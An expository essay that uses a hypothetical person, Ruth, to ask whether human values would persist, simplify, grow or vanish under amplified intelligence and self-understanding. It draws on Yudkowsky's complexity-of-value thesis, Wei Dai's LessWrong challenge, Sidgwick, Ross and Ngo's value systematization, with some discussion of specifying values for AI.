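# Whether human values would survive amplified human intelligence and self-understanding

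## What it would mean for values to survive

People care about many things, and philosophers have long disputed whether those things come down to a few. A newer form of the dispute, which comes largely from writers on artificial intelligence, is about whether people would still care about as many things as they do now if they became much more intelligent and understood their own minds much better. The question belongs to moral philosophy, but it also matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that act on human values, because the builders have to decide which values they mean.

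Ruth, a hypothetical person, loves her two children and loves music, especially Bach. She gets angry when a colleague takes credit for someone else's work, even if she has nothing to gain by objecting, and she would never spend two holidays in the same place. Suppose a treatment makes her far more intelligent and gives her an accurate view of her own motives. She learns, for example, that some of her anger at unfairness is envy, and that she travels partly for the stories she can tell afterwards. She might still care about all the same things, exactly as before. Or she might conclude that pleasure was the only thing she had ever wanted, and that Bach was one way of getting it.

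Ruth's *apparent values* are the ones she seems to have, judging by what she now does, feels and says. Her *endorsed values* are the ones she would stand by after full reflection. *Amplification* is the large increase in her intelligence, by whatever means. *Self-understanding* is accurate knowledge of what her motives are, how they work and where they came from.

Apparent and endorsed values already differ in ordinary life. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes three people with desires about their own desires. Mary wants cake and wishes she did not. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Ryan stopped desiring his wife after a brain injury and wishes he still did. Granting Mary's wish would remove a desire, but granting Anthony's or Ryan's would add one, so reflection can add values as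 well as remove them.

### Intelligence without self-understanding

Ruth could become more intelligent without coming to understand herself better. Muehlhauser and Helm use "intelligence" in a sense common among AI researchers, to mean the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide variety of environments. A person could have a great deal of that ability and not know why she has the goals she has.

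People seem to be poor judges of their own motives. In an experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm recount, Johansson and colleagues showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes, by sleight of hand, the other one, and asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made. One man cited the woman's smile, though he had picked a solemn face. Patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres do something similar. When experimenters flashed the command "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, he got up and walked. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the command, and he explained that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

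Choosing between two faces seen for a few seconds is very different from a mother's love, and split-brain patients are not typical. But these cases still show that people can explain themselves fluently whether or not they have any access to the cause. More intelligence might therefore make Ruth's explanations of herself more fluent without making them truer. She could also understand herself better without becoming more intelligent, for example if a good psychologist told her the truth about her envy. So when someone predicts that "wiser" people would value different things, we should ask whether greater intelligence or better self-understanding is supposed to cause the change. Greater intelligence by itself would mainly help Ruth achieve her ends, while self-understanding is a more obvious source of reasons to disown one of them.

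### The complexity of value

How much Ruth could lose depends on how much her values contain. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, the community site that hosted much of this discussion, presents the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no small set of simple rules generates them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because one line of code prints them, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Human values can be compressed somewhat, since the desire to survive explains a great many human actions, but people also want other things.

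The writer most associated with the thesis is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value* (2016), a later article with the same title, gives a reason to expect that attempts at radical compression will fail. Most strings of data do not compress. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes, and fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of 990 bytes or less, each of which prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in 2⁷⁹ can therefore lose even ten bytes. (Yudkowsky gives the much more cautious bound of one in 1,024.)

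But the arithmetic applies to randomly chosen strings, and human values did not arise at random. A table of planetary positions also looks irregular, yet a few laws of motion generate it. Yudkowsky grants that good reasoning about facts has a simple core, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped human reasoning on problems such as finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and people later used the same reasoning to develop general relativity. Values may have a simple core too.

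*Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives his answer. Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes an organism passes on, including those it helps its relatives pass on. An agent that wanted only fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because food leads to offspring, and it would give up sweets on learning that they did harm. But evolution works by small changes and could not build such an agent. No human had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and no animal brain could connect fat eaten in autumn with young born the next summer. Selection could, however, favour brains that found rewarding the things that tended to go with reproduction, such as sweet food, sex, nests, strong alliances, the welfare of siblings and the discovery of useful truths. When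 hominids later became capable of general planning, they planned how to get these same rewards, because that took a far smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around one goal. The result was "a thousand shards of desire", which people still act on when doing so does not lead to reproduction, as with contraception, chocolate and recordings of Bach.

This account persuasively explains why Ruth does not worry about her genetic fitness, but it is weaker as proof that her drives have nothing in common. Every step works through reward, so a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, could reply that reward is the core Yudkowsky says is missing. The account is also about apparent values, since it explains how Ruth acquired her drives but not which of them she would keep.

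William Frankena, an American moral philosopher, drew up in 1973 what is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, one of the most comprehensive lists of things good for their own sake. Rearranged a little, it runs as follows:

- life, consciousness, activity, health and strength
- pleasures and satisfactions, happiness, contentment
- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom
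- beauty, aesthetic experience, and harmony and proportion, both in the things one contemplates and in one's own life
- virtue, and a just distribution of goods and evils
- love, friendship, cooperation, reputation and esteem
- power, achievement, self-expression and freedom
- peace and security, but also adventure and novelty

Everything Ruth loves is somewhere on the list. A sceptic will say that many of the items are means to others, and that freedom, for example, is good because free people are happier. Yudkowsky tests such claims by looking for a third option. A little more freedom may well make Ruth happier, but if happiness were all that mattered, the best outcome would be a great number of brains set permanently to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Anyone who recoils from that outcome values freedom for more than its effects. The test is good for identifying apparent values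 but less informative about endorsed ones, because it relies on how people react now, and Ruth might no longer recoil if she had thought about it for much longer.

A person who values many things can also have a morality with few principles. Frankena, in *Ethics*, held that all the moral virtues derive from benevolence and justice, and that courage, honesty and gratitude are forms of these two so far as they are moral virtues. The LessWrong wiki entry similarly suggests that only a manageable subset of human values may be morally relevant. Ruth could then keep her taste for Bach and still end up with a very simple view of what she owes other people.

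### Fragility

People often conflate the complexity of human values with a second thesis, that value is *fragile*. Complexity is how much it takes to specify human values, while fragility is how much is lost if a part goes missing. The LessWrong wiki entry compares fragility to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not reach someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. The two properties are independent, since a telephone number is fragile but very short, and a large photograph takes a great deal of data to specify but barely changes if it loses a few pixels.

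Yudkowsky argues that human values are both complex and fragile. In *Value is Fragile* (2009, also on Read the Sequences), he imagines minds that have nearly everything humans value but lack one thing. One lacks only boredom, and it replays a single optimal experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people value but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it enjoys the sense of discovery without discovering anything and the sense of having helped a friend without helping one. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he does not know whether this last mind is possible. He does not think every loss would be fatal, but he thinks some would be. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would do the most damage.

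Much of the horror comes from the power all three minds have to remake the universe to suit themselves. If Ruth alone stopped minding repetition, she would take the same holiday every year and the world would be hardly any worse. Fragility matters most when someone copies values into a very powerful system, or when a whole civilisation changes in the same way at once.

### Reflective equilibrium

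Endorsed values are those that survive "full reflection", so identifying them requires a method of reflection. The usual candidate comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. A person starts from her considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is calm, is reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other, and when they all agree she has reached *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose Ruth is sure that she should save her own child before two strangers' children, but is also drawn to the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally. She can restrict the principle or give up the judgment, and the method does not determine which she should do.

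The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, in which a person makes only minor changes to her initial judgments, from the wide version that Rawls preferred. In the wide version, she considers every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from psychology, biology and economics, and she may give up any of her judgments. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points" and allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically. No actual person can consider all of this, but amplified intelligence would let her get further, and self-understanding would supply some of the psychology.

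Whether she would end up with fewer values depends largely on how strongly she wants her principles to be few, and that preference is itself one of the things she is reflecting on. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes a narrow version in which the principles systematize her judgments "in parsimonious fashion", which already favours simplicity. But Rawls also once defined equilibrium as agreement among judgments at all levels of generality, without mentioning principles. Under that definition, she could end up with a utilitarian's single general judgment or with countless specific ones.

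Ruth might also reach different conclusions on different occasions. Rawls conceded that the result may depend on the starting judgments or the course of reflection. Some evidence supports this worry. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of the method answer that people can learn about such biases and allow for them. Ruth would be well placed to try, since she now sees her own motives accurately. But she could know that the order of cases had influenced her without knowing which order had misled her.

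Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can finally establish the complexity thesis without first settling on a metaethics, an account of what makes moral claims correct, and he gives reflective equilibrium as an example. Muehlhauser and Helm argue at length that the values now in human brains are complex, but suggest that values after reflection "might be simpler and easier to specify". These claims are consistent because the first is about apparent values and the second is about endorsed ones. Wei Dai's challenge to the thesis is based on the difference between the two. That difference is also why coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, starts from what wiser humans would want instead of what people want today.

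### Four outcomes

Broadly, four things could happen to Ruth's values. They could *persist*, so that she understands exactly why she loves her children and loves them as before. They could *become simpler*, if she comes to see music, fairness and novelty as ways to reach one or two things that matter. They could *become more complex*. She might hear structure in music that she used to miss and come to care about it, or find, as Ryan and Anthony did, that she wants to want more than she does. Or they could *disappear*, if she sees through each of her motives and finds nothing to replace them. A mixture is also fairly likely. For example, her ethics might become simpler while her tastes become more complex. If she exchanged her values for an unrelated set that was just as rich, the old values would still have disappeared, even if her life looked full from outside.

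Predicting which of these would happen is different from judging whether it would be bad, but the two are easy to confuse. People infer that a change would be an improvement because intelligent people would make it, or that intelligent people would never make it because it sounds dreadful. Neither inference is valid without further argument.

Whether a change in values counts as a loss depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose that Ruth comes to care only about the total happiness of all sentient beings, and gives her children no special place. This is a terrible loss by her old standards but the correction of a bias by her new ones. The LessWrong wiki entry uses the old standards when it defines fragility by what most people would *now* find unacceptable. Yudkowsky himself allows more change. In *Value is Fragile* he welcomes a future full of beings with pleasures he could not share,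 provided that it inherits human morals and also human "metamorals", by which he means the standards people use when they revise their morals. On that view, Ruth's values could survive even if she dropped several items on Frankena's list, as long as her reasons were of a kind she already respected.

Moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, have a third standard. Some of them treat reflective equilibrium as evidence about those truths, so the later Ruth may have discovered a moral truth. Rawls, more cautiously, called the method "a kind of psychology" that did not presuppose objective moral truths. On that reading, even a perfect forecast of where Ruth's reflection would end would not settle whether she ought to take the treatment.

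## Wei Dai's argument that reflection may leave only simple values

In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for an early proposal for digital money, challenged the complexity thesis in a short post on LessWrong. He asked why anyone should think human values are complex if we don't count every motive as a value.

Dai was building on a series of posts by the blogger Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain. In one of them, *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, someone asks a man called Bob how long a homeless man should go to prison for stealing $1,000, and Bob says ten years. After Bob has forgotten the question, the same person asks about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and Bob says five years. He gives the same answers whenever the questions come separately, but if he sees the two answers side by side, he will probably decide he was prejudiced and change them.

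An equation could in principle predict the sentences Bob gives thieves, perhaps with terms for the thief's wealth, how recently Bob has eaten and whether his local team won. Bob would be horrified to see it, so Yvain is reluctant to call it Bob's preference and calls it a tendency instead. Yvain thinks the closest thing anyone has to a preference is a tendency that has reached equilibrium with all their other tendencies.

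### The argument

Dai's argument treats a great many human motives as possibly like Bob's equation:

1. Natural selection gave people many separate motives, for the reasons in Yudkowsky's evolutionary essay on Read the Sequences.
2. A person's actual values are the ones she would endorse in reflective equilibrium.
3. Many of her motives may be mere behaviour, and she might discard them after enough reflection.
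4. The complexity of her motives therefore does not show that her actual values are complex.

Dai claims only that he knows of no reason why human values must be complex, not that they are simple. The third step also has some support from how philosophers understand reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium partly because our everyday judgments may contain "irregularities and distortions". A method for removing distortions will presumably remove some of the content of those judgments, though nobody can say in advance how much.

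Bob's case supports simplicity less than it seems to. One of Yvain's readers suggested that people picture the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the fund manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If so, Bob's harsher sentence reflects a concern about violence, and he would lose something he cares about by "correcting" it too quickly. Another reader pointed out that even arbitrary preferences become consistent if you add enough terms to the formula. Bob gains consistency by reflecting, but consistent values can still be very complex.

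Yvain does not always side with the simple rule. Suppose a stranger threatens to do you an unimaginably large harm unless you give him $5. The chance that he can do it is minute, but if the harm is large enough, the harm multiplied by that chance still outweighs losing $5, so by the simple rule you should pay. Most people would refuse. Yvain says he would rather give up consistency than pay, so even someone who values consistency may keep a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple principle.

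### Boredom, and reasons to create a value

A commenter asked Dai whether he would really discard boredom, sympathy for other people, or the desire not to have some outside agent optimise his life too hard. Dai said he might, but decided while answering that "discard" was the wrong word. In his view, people start with intuitions and have to build preferences out of them, so they need a reason to create each value, and having no reason to drop it is not enough.

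Suppose Ruth examines her love of Bach and finds no argument for it or against it. She keeps it if values stay until there is an argument against them, but gives it up if they need an argument in their favor. If she has hundreds of inclinations like this, the burden of proof alone could settle whether her values end up complex or simple.

Dai used boredom to show how the test works. He felt bored and acted on it, but he sometimes wished he got bored less easily, so he did not want to turn boredom into a preference as it stood. He was still reluctant about a future in which nobody is ever bored and people enjoy the same thing over and over. He traced this reluctance to an aversion to triviality, meaning things that look too easy. The only explanation he could think of for this aversion was signalling, because he wanted to show that he was the kind of person who likes a challenge. He did not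 want to base his actual preferences on that. After he had thought long enough about sympathy and the desire for independence, it also became unclear to him why he would keep them.

Yudkowsky values boredom but would also change it, since nobody wants to be bored with breathing. He imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game fresh until it gains access to its own code and sees the same routine running repeatedly. He has a small fear that understanding intelligence completely would have the same effect on him, though he does not expect it to. His solution is to limit boredom to activities between these extremes, so that a mind tires of replaying one level of a video game but never of breathing or thinking. Yudkowsky and Dai therefore agree that reflection would change boredom, but disagree about whether anyone needs a reason to keep some form of it.

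Dai's diagnosis may well be right about some people, but he reached it by introspection, and he settled on signalling because nothing else came to mind. Introspection can produce false explanations, as it did for the men who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had not chosen. Signalling was also a popular explanation on LessWrong at the time, so it would have occurred to him easily whether or not it was true. Dai has since gone further in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he calls morality and values "in large part a status game" and adds that people seldom discuss this because talking about status hurts their own.

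Demanding a reason for every value also creates a problem, because a reason to want one thing usually depends on wanting something else. Ruth might create a preference for music because it gives her pleasure, but then she needs a reason to want pleasure. If she has to keep going, she will end up with no values at all, rather than simple ones. If she may stop at pleasure because it seems good in itself, she could just as well stop at her children, who seem to her to matter at least as much. Dai's test favours simple values only if a further argument shows that pleasure is a better place to stop, and his post does not contain one.

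### A brain full of accidents

Several people in the thread thought that Dai had the burden of proof backwards. One argued that human values are unlikely to be simple, because only a few of the many possible values are. For a person to have one of those few, the brain would need a clean design that put that particular goal in charge, but the brain is full of accidental complexity. Expecting it to amount to a simple goal would be like expecting the air molecules in a room to gather in one corner and form a regular grid.

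Dai replied by asking how much of the brain's complexity is relevant. Some people with Tourette's syndrome curse at random, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others, but hardly anyone would call the details of the brain that produce these behaviors values. To get from a complex brain to complex values, one has to show that much of that complexity matters, even for people who would throw it out on reflection. His opponent answered that simplicity is a rare property, so anyone who expects it needs strong evidence. Another participant doubted that simplicity is so rare, since much of mathematics is simple.

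The comparison with air is weaker than it looks. Air molecules left to themselves will not form a grid, but water molecules form one on their own whenever water freezes. The likelihood of simple values similarly depends on how reflection works. If it only sampled from Ruth's motives, simple values would be very unlikely, but if it involves looking for general principles and dropping whatever does not fit, they could be likely. The accidents in her brain make it improbable that her values are simple now, but they are much weaker evidence about the result of a process that may favour simplicity.

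### How simple is utilitarianism?

A different objection is that even the moral theories people call simple are not very simple. Utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible, takes one sentence to state. One commenter listed some of the questions that a utilitarian still has to answer (the numbers below are only illustrations):

- *What counts as a pleasure, a pain or a preference?* If a program records its satisfaction as a number, does it become ten times as valuable when the number is ten times as large? How much value is left if someone gradually strips the memory and intelligence out of a mind?
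- *How should we count?* If a computer runs two identical copies of a happy mind, it is unclear whether there is twice as much happiness.
- *Should we maximise the total or the average?* Suppose there are ten people with a welfare of 10 each, and ten more people come into existence with a welfare of 4. The total rises from 100 to 140, but the average falls from 10 to 7.
- *What if the universe is infinite?* Suppose it holds infinitely many people at +1 and infinitely many at −1. If we add them up alternately, the running total goes back and forth between 1 and 0. If we take two happy people for each unhappy one, it grows without limit, although the people are the same.

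Changing a single answer can dramatically change what the theory recommends. Dai accepted this but argued that if all values are complex, human values need not be much more complex than those of a machine that only maximises pleasure. The commenter agreed, and was more confident that all values are complex than that the evolutionary argument was sound.

The questions on the list differ in how much complexity they add. Choosing between total and average welfare takes one bit of information, so a utilitarian could settle a hundred such questions and still have a very short theory. Yudkowsky says Frankena's list, by comparison, would not fit into one page of Python code. The definition of pleasure is the hardest to settle, because nobody has a criterion for identifying pleasure in an arbitrary physical system, and we do not know how long one would be. If it had to include a lot of detail about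 the human nervous system, utilitarianism would bring back much of the complexity it seemed to remove.

### Values that defend themselves

The same commenter expected much of the complexity of human desires to survive reflection, because many values are *self-defending*, meaning that having the value gives a person a reason to keep it. Ruth wants her children to be safe. If she considers giving up this desire, she can foresee that she would protect them less, and she objects because she still wants them to be safe. Her taste for new places is also self-defending, because a life without it looks monotonous to her now. The commenter added that such values are not much more arbitrary than a form of hedonism detailed enough to answer the questions above, so anyone who rejects the love of one's children as arbitrary should be ready to reject hedonism too.

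Another participant replied that beliefs can also defend themselves, and that this is no reason to hold them. A man who is sure that all critics of his religion are liars will not learn much from them. People who reflect on their values might likewise reject the self-defending ones as false theories. But this comparison works only if values can be false. Ruth's attachment to her children could be a mistake that protects itself if there is a moral truth. If there isn't, the value seems to need no more support than the fact that she would go on wanting them to be safe.

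The prediction that having a value makes people resist losing it is plausible for love but less so for boredom, which Dai sometimes wished he had less of. Even his sympathy did not make him object much when he imagined life without it, though he might have objected more if someone had been about to remove it.

Dai was willing to suppose that Yudkowsky's own values would remain rich after reflection, but he doubted that everyone's would. People largely share their evolved motives, but they begin with different moral intuitions, and Dai thought that reflecting on those intuitions tends to make people's values diverge. Someone with a strong intuition that values should be simple could end up with simple values without making any mistake.

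One reader answered that this intuition might itself not survive self-understanding. People would learn how human psychology makes things seem simpler than they are. They would also notice that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts and not to values. Occam's razor is the rule that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well. Complexity cannot make Ruth's love of Bach less probable, because her love of Bach is not a hypothesis.

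Even if ethical theories are hypotheses, as a moral realist could say, it is unclear which kinds of simplicity make a theory more likely to be true. *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare* (2021), a blog post, points out that hedonists presumably do not think there are fewer pleasures in the world just because that would mean fewer things of value. Perhaps simplicity concerns only how many types of thing a theory admits, but then someone who believes in many goods can reply that they all belong to a single type, the things that are good for people.

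I find this the most interesting exchange in the thread.

 

Self-understanding is supposed to show Ruth that some of her motives are unworthy of her, and a preference for simplicity could be one of them. If people keep that preference, they may go on replacing their values with fewer, broader ones, a process that the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes in *Value systematization*.

### Where reflection starts

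If a preference for simplicity can decide the result of reflection, a dislike of simplicity can too. One commenter took reflective equilibrium to be the end point of unlimited rounds of self-modification. The commenter would begin by strengthening the safeguards against simplification, while Dai would begin by weakening his, so they could end up with very different values. The commenter added that a stupid person would end up with stupid values, and concluded that the idea of reflective equilibrium was almost useless.

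Dai agreed that people could diverge, and thought that thinking alone could cause this, without any change to their brains. He also agreed with those who doubted that a unique equilibrium exists. He had used the equilibrium only as an example of what "actual values" might mean, to show that the evolutionary argument does not settle whether those values are complex.

That defence works, but it limits what the argument can show, because reflection may simplify Dai's values but not his critic's. Dai now also doubts that most people can reflect on their values in a positive way at all, because they lack both the cognitive capacity and a reasonable philosophical tradition. Amplification would supply the capacity, but a more intelligent Ruth would still need to get the tradition from another source.

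### Writing values into an AI

The dispute mattered in practice to people who wanted to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky states the complexity thesis as a claim about an AI that has to do the right thing without looking at humans any further. He says its preferences would need to contain a large amount of data. One commenter observed that what they find tasty depends on fat, salt, texture, the weather and everything they ate that week. But an AI that can look at people could still be given the short instruction "Give people food they find tasty", because it can learn those details from them.

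Programmers cannot write out complex endorsed values by hand, so they would need a procedure for working them out from people, such as coherent extrapolated volition. Dai argued that if endorsed values may instead be simple, someone might discover them within a few decades and write them directly into an AI. He did not recommend this and preferred to work on how philosophical reasoning itself should proceed, but he thought that this preference needed a better defence than the complexity of value.

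The commenter who had listed utilitarianism's open questions was sceptical, since utilitarians had made little progress on them in sixty years. Dai answered that until recently they had had little motive to be so precise, and that a person can work out what they would endorse without everyone else agreeing. The commenter replied that someone who is slightly uncertain about each of many questions will still probably get at least one wrong. For example, if a utilitarian has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of ten independent questions correctly, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Dai wondered whether someone with no intuition about a question might reasonably count as indifferent to the answer. That would help with some of the open questions, but hardly with the question of what counts as pain.

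Dai also discussed a more modest case with a commenter called cousin_it, about an AI that fetches a cheeseburger. The AI must not kill the neighbour's dog for meat, which seems to require detailed knowledge of what people care about. Dai suggested instead a short rule that penalises anything consequential, except a cheeseburger, that crosses a boundary drawn around the AI. But deciding what is consequential takes some of the same knowledge the rule was meant to avoid, because heat and noise cross the boundary harmlessly while a persuasive message might not. Dai is right that there are far too many short rules for anyone to have ruled them all out, but this doesn't help anyone find a good one.

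### Simple values and complex futures

In a separate post, Dai warned against inferring simple values from a simple future, or vice versa. People who dislike the idea of simple values often picture a simple future, such as a universe full of identical happy brains. Dai imagined an alien with every human value plus a desire to fill the universe with *orgasmium*, matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible. The alien cares about this goal far more than anything else, but he behaves much like a human while it is out of reach. If he passes his values to a superintelligent AI, the future will be simple, although his values are at least as complex as ours.

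Simple values need not lead to simple outcomes either. One of Dai's readers gave the example of Go, where the single goal of winning leads to an explosion of complexity. Another reader pointed out a limit. Given a finite set of possible outcomes, a short program can check each one and pick the best, so

K(best outcome) ≤ K(set of outcomes) + K(utility function) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant. A simple goal can therefore produce something very intricate, but the result still has a short description if the set of outcomes has one. A further objection was that the machinery an AI builds in pursuit of a simple goal may be intricate in a way that nobody values. What people care about is more like a society of conscious minds.

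Ruth's varied life is therefore weak evidence about her values. She might care about many things, or she might care only about pleasure and get it from Bach one evening and her children the next. She could also come to have simple values without her life becoming dull.

Dai went further, arguing that most of humanity's values do not *scale*, meaning that people can satisfy them fairly easily with the resources of a galaxy. If only a few values can always be satisfied further with more resources, an AI with just those few might give us almost everything we want. Suppose friendship can never be worth more than 100 units to Ruth, while pleasure is worth one unit for every unit of resources. With a million units of resources, she loses at most about 0.01 per cent of the total if friendship is left out.

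Dai hesitated to publish this because he thought underestimating the complexity of value was arguably the greater danger. He also pointed out that the arithmetic depends on adding the values together. If friendship and pleasure are multiplied instead, leaving out friendship reduces the total to zero, however much pleasure there is. Multiplying seems closer to what most people think about Yudkowsky's example of a mind that enjoys the sense of discovery without discovering anything.

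## Utilitarianism as a case of many values reduced to one

Dai argued that reflection might leave people with simple values, and utilitarians are the best-known people who say this happened to them. They start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to believe that only one thing ultimately matters, usually happiness. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, set out the reasoning behind this change in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He relied almost entirely on argument, so his case suggests how better reasoning might change Ruth's values even if she learned nothing new about her own motives.

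### From many duties to one

Suppose Ruth believes that she should keep her promises, be fair and be kind. Sidgwick would ask her to make these rules precise. Does a promise bind her if the other person lied to get it? What if keeping it would now hurt the person she made it to? Does fairness mean paying people for their effort or for their results? And how much more kindness does she owe her sister than a stranger?

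Sidgwick held that a moral axiom must have clear terms, seem self-evident after careful reflection, be consistent with the other axioms, and have the agreement of competent judges. He thought the ordinary moral rules failed these tests. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep promises, for example, but the agreement disappears once someone makes the rule precise enough to settle hard cases.

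A few more abstract principles did better, and he used them to argue roughly as follows:

1. From the point of view of the universe, as Sidgwick put it, one person's good is no more important than another's.
2. A rational person should aim at good in general, and not only at some part of it.
3. So Ruth should give other people's good as much weight as her own, unless it is smaller, less certain or harder for her to bring about.
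4. Happiness is the only thing that is good in itself.
5. So Ruth should produce as much happiness as she can.

Utilitarianism treats the ordinary duties as means to happiness. Keeping promises is useful because it lets people make plans together, and most of the exceptions people already allow are cases where keeping the promise would do no good. If honesty and kindness conflict, a utilitarian can ask which would produce more happiness. Sidgwick thought ordinary people had largely been utilitarians without knowing it.

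Step 3 removes the special weight Ruth gives her own children, although Sidgwick thought that parents generally produce more happiness by loving their own children most. Step 4, which has weaker support, removes everything on Frankena's list except happiness. Sidgwick asked readers whether knowledge, beauty or virtue would still seem worth pursuing if it made nobody's conscious life more desirable. Many people answer yes. His student G. E. Moore agreed that we should produce as much good as possible, but he counted love and the enjoyment of beauty as great goods in their own right. So someone can care about everyone equally and still value things other than happiness.

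Sidgwick himself reduced a very long list of values to two principles, not one. He also thought it reasonable for a person to aim at her own greatest happiness, and he could find no argument that would refute a consistent egoist. He concluded that practical reason contained two fundamental principles that could conflict, unless something such as a just God made duty and self-interest coincide. His reduction also leaves open the questions about pleasure and counting that Dai's critics listed.

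### Ross's plural duties

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross defended the opposite view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought we have several basic duties: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs we have done, to return favours, to see that people get what they deserve, to help others, to improve ourselves and to avoid harming anyone. He called these *prima facie* duties. Each counts in favour of an act, but none always overrides the others.

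Ross imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. A utilitarian has to say that we should break the promise. Ross thought we plainly should not, although he agreed that a large enough gain would justify breaking it. His totals already include the damage that breaking the promise would do to trust, so a utilitarian can't cite that damage as a reason to keep it. Ross also thought that utilitarians gave the wrong explanation even when they gave the right answer, because someone who keeps a promise is usually thinking about having made it and hardly at all about the consequences.

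Ross treated the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of a science, and he warned against "a hastily reached simplicity". The drawback of his view is that it gives no formula for settling conflicts between duties. If Ruth can keep her promise to a friend or help an injured stranger, but not both, she has to use her judgment. Ross pointed out that utilitarians also have to use judgment when they compare very different goods. Even he simplified a little, by suggesting that the duties of justice, beneficence and self-improvement might all fall under a duty to produce as much good as possible.

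Sidgwick and Ross differed mainly in what they did when a simple principle conflicted with a firm judgment, and it is hard to believe that they differed because one of them was more intelligent. Professional philosophers also remain divided about utilitarianism in surveys. A more intelligent Ruth would still have to decide what to do when a principle and a judgment conflict. A utilitarian can try to resolve the conflict by explaining where the conflicting judgments came from, as Joshua Greene and Peter Singer do, but then the argument no longer depends on reasoning alone.

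### Simplicity against conservatism

Sidgwick did what Richard Ngo calls *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to treat its values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In *Value systematization*, Ngo compares this to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Physicists want a simple theory that fits their observations. People revising their values also want simplicity, but they want to preserve what they already care about too, a preference Ngo calls *conservatism*.

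Utilitarianism is his clearest example. It gives answers where ordinary morality is unclear, but people who accept it have to give up many intuitions, so he thinks it mainly attracts those who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. His other examples are milder. Someone who dislikes several kinds of harm to nature may become an environmentalist, or a child who wants to win games may grow into an adult who wants to achieve great things. One reader objected that utilitarianism is only an *attempted* systematization because it gives up far too much, just as a physical theory could be very simple but predict the wrong world.

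Ngo also observes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. Ruth can like olives and hate capers without looking for a principle behind it. Morality may be unusual in prompting that urge, and perhaps only in some people. A commenter pointed to Jonathan Haidt's research, which used stories about disgusting acts that harmed nobody. Educated Westerners were the most likely to ask whether anyone had been hurt, while working-class people more often condemned the acts without citing harm. If schooling produces much of the urge to systematize, we shouldn't assume that intelligence alone would.

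Dai suggested several explanations for the urge in his comments on the post. People may simplify their values so that they can reason about them explicitly, since human symbolic reasoning is limited. They may be competing for status as moral philosophers, or showing their neighbours that they hold the approved values. Or they may be carrying over a taste for simplicity from science, where it works very well. If Ruth simplifies because she can't reason with a long list of values, amplification should reduce the pressure to simplify, but if she does it because simple theories appeal to her, amplification may leave that pressure unchanged or even increase it.

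### Why replace the old values at all?

The longest objection in the comments was that systematizing values seems pointless to the person doing it. If Ruth values three things and discovers one principle that roughly generates them, why would she start to care about the principle instead? She could use it as a shortcut when she is in a hurry and occasionally check that it still serves the three things.

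The commenter's own explanation was that people think about the world at several levels of detail. Someone who likes Alice and Bob finds it convenient, when thinking about politics, to treat this as liking people in general. The general value is only a tool, but people forget where it came from, so those who spend a lot of time thinking about large groups drift towards utilitarianism. If this is right, people simplify their values partly because they forget, and an amplified Ruth with a better memory would simplify hers less.

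Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to keep unchanged. Ruth is against lying, but she may not have decided whether a misleading silence counts as a lie, or what to do when honesty conflicts with loyalty. A broader principle settles such questions, which changes what she means by honesty. The commenter answered that people already act when their values conflict, because one value turns out to be stronger. Dai similarly asked why people shouldn't just go with whichever intuition feels stronger at the time. Ngo is surely right that many values are vague, but Ruth could also clear up the vagueness by adding exceptions to her rules, which would make them longer.

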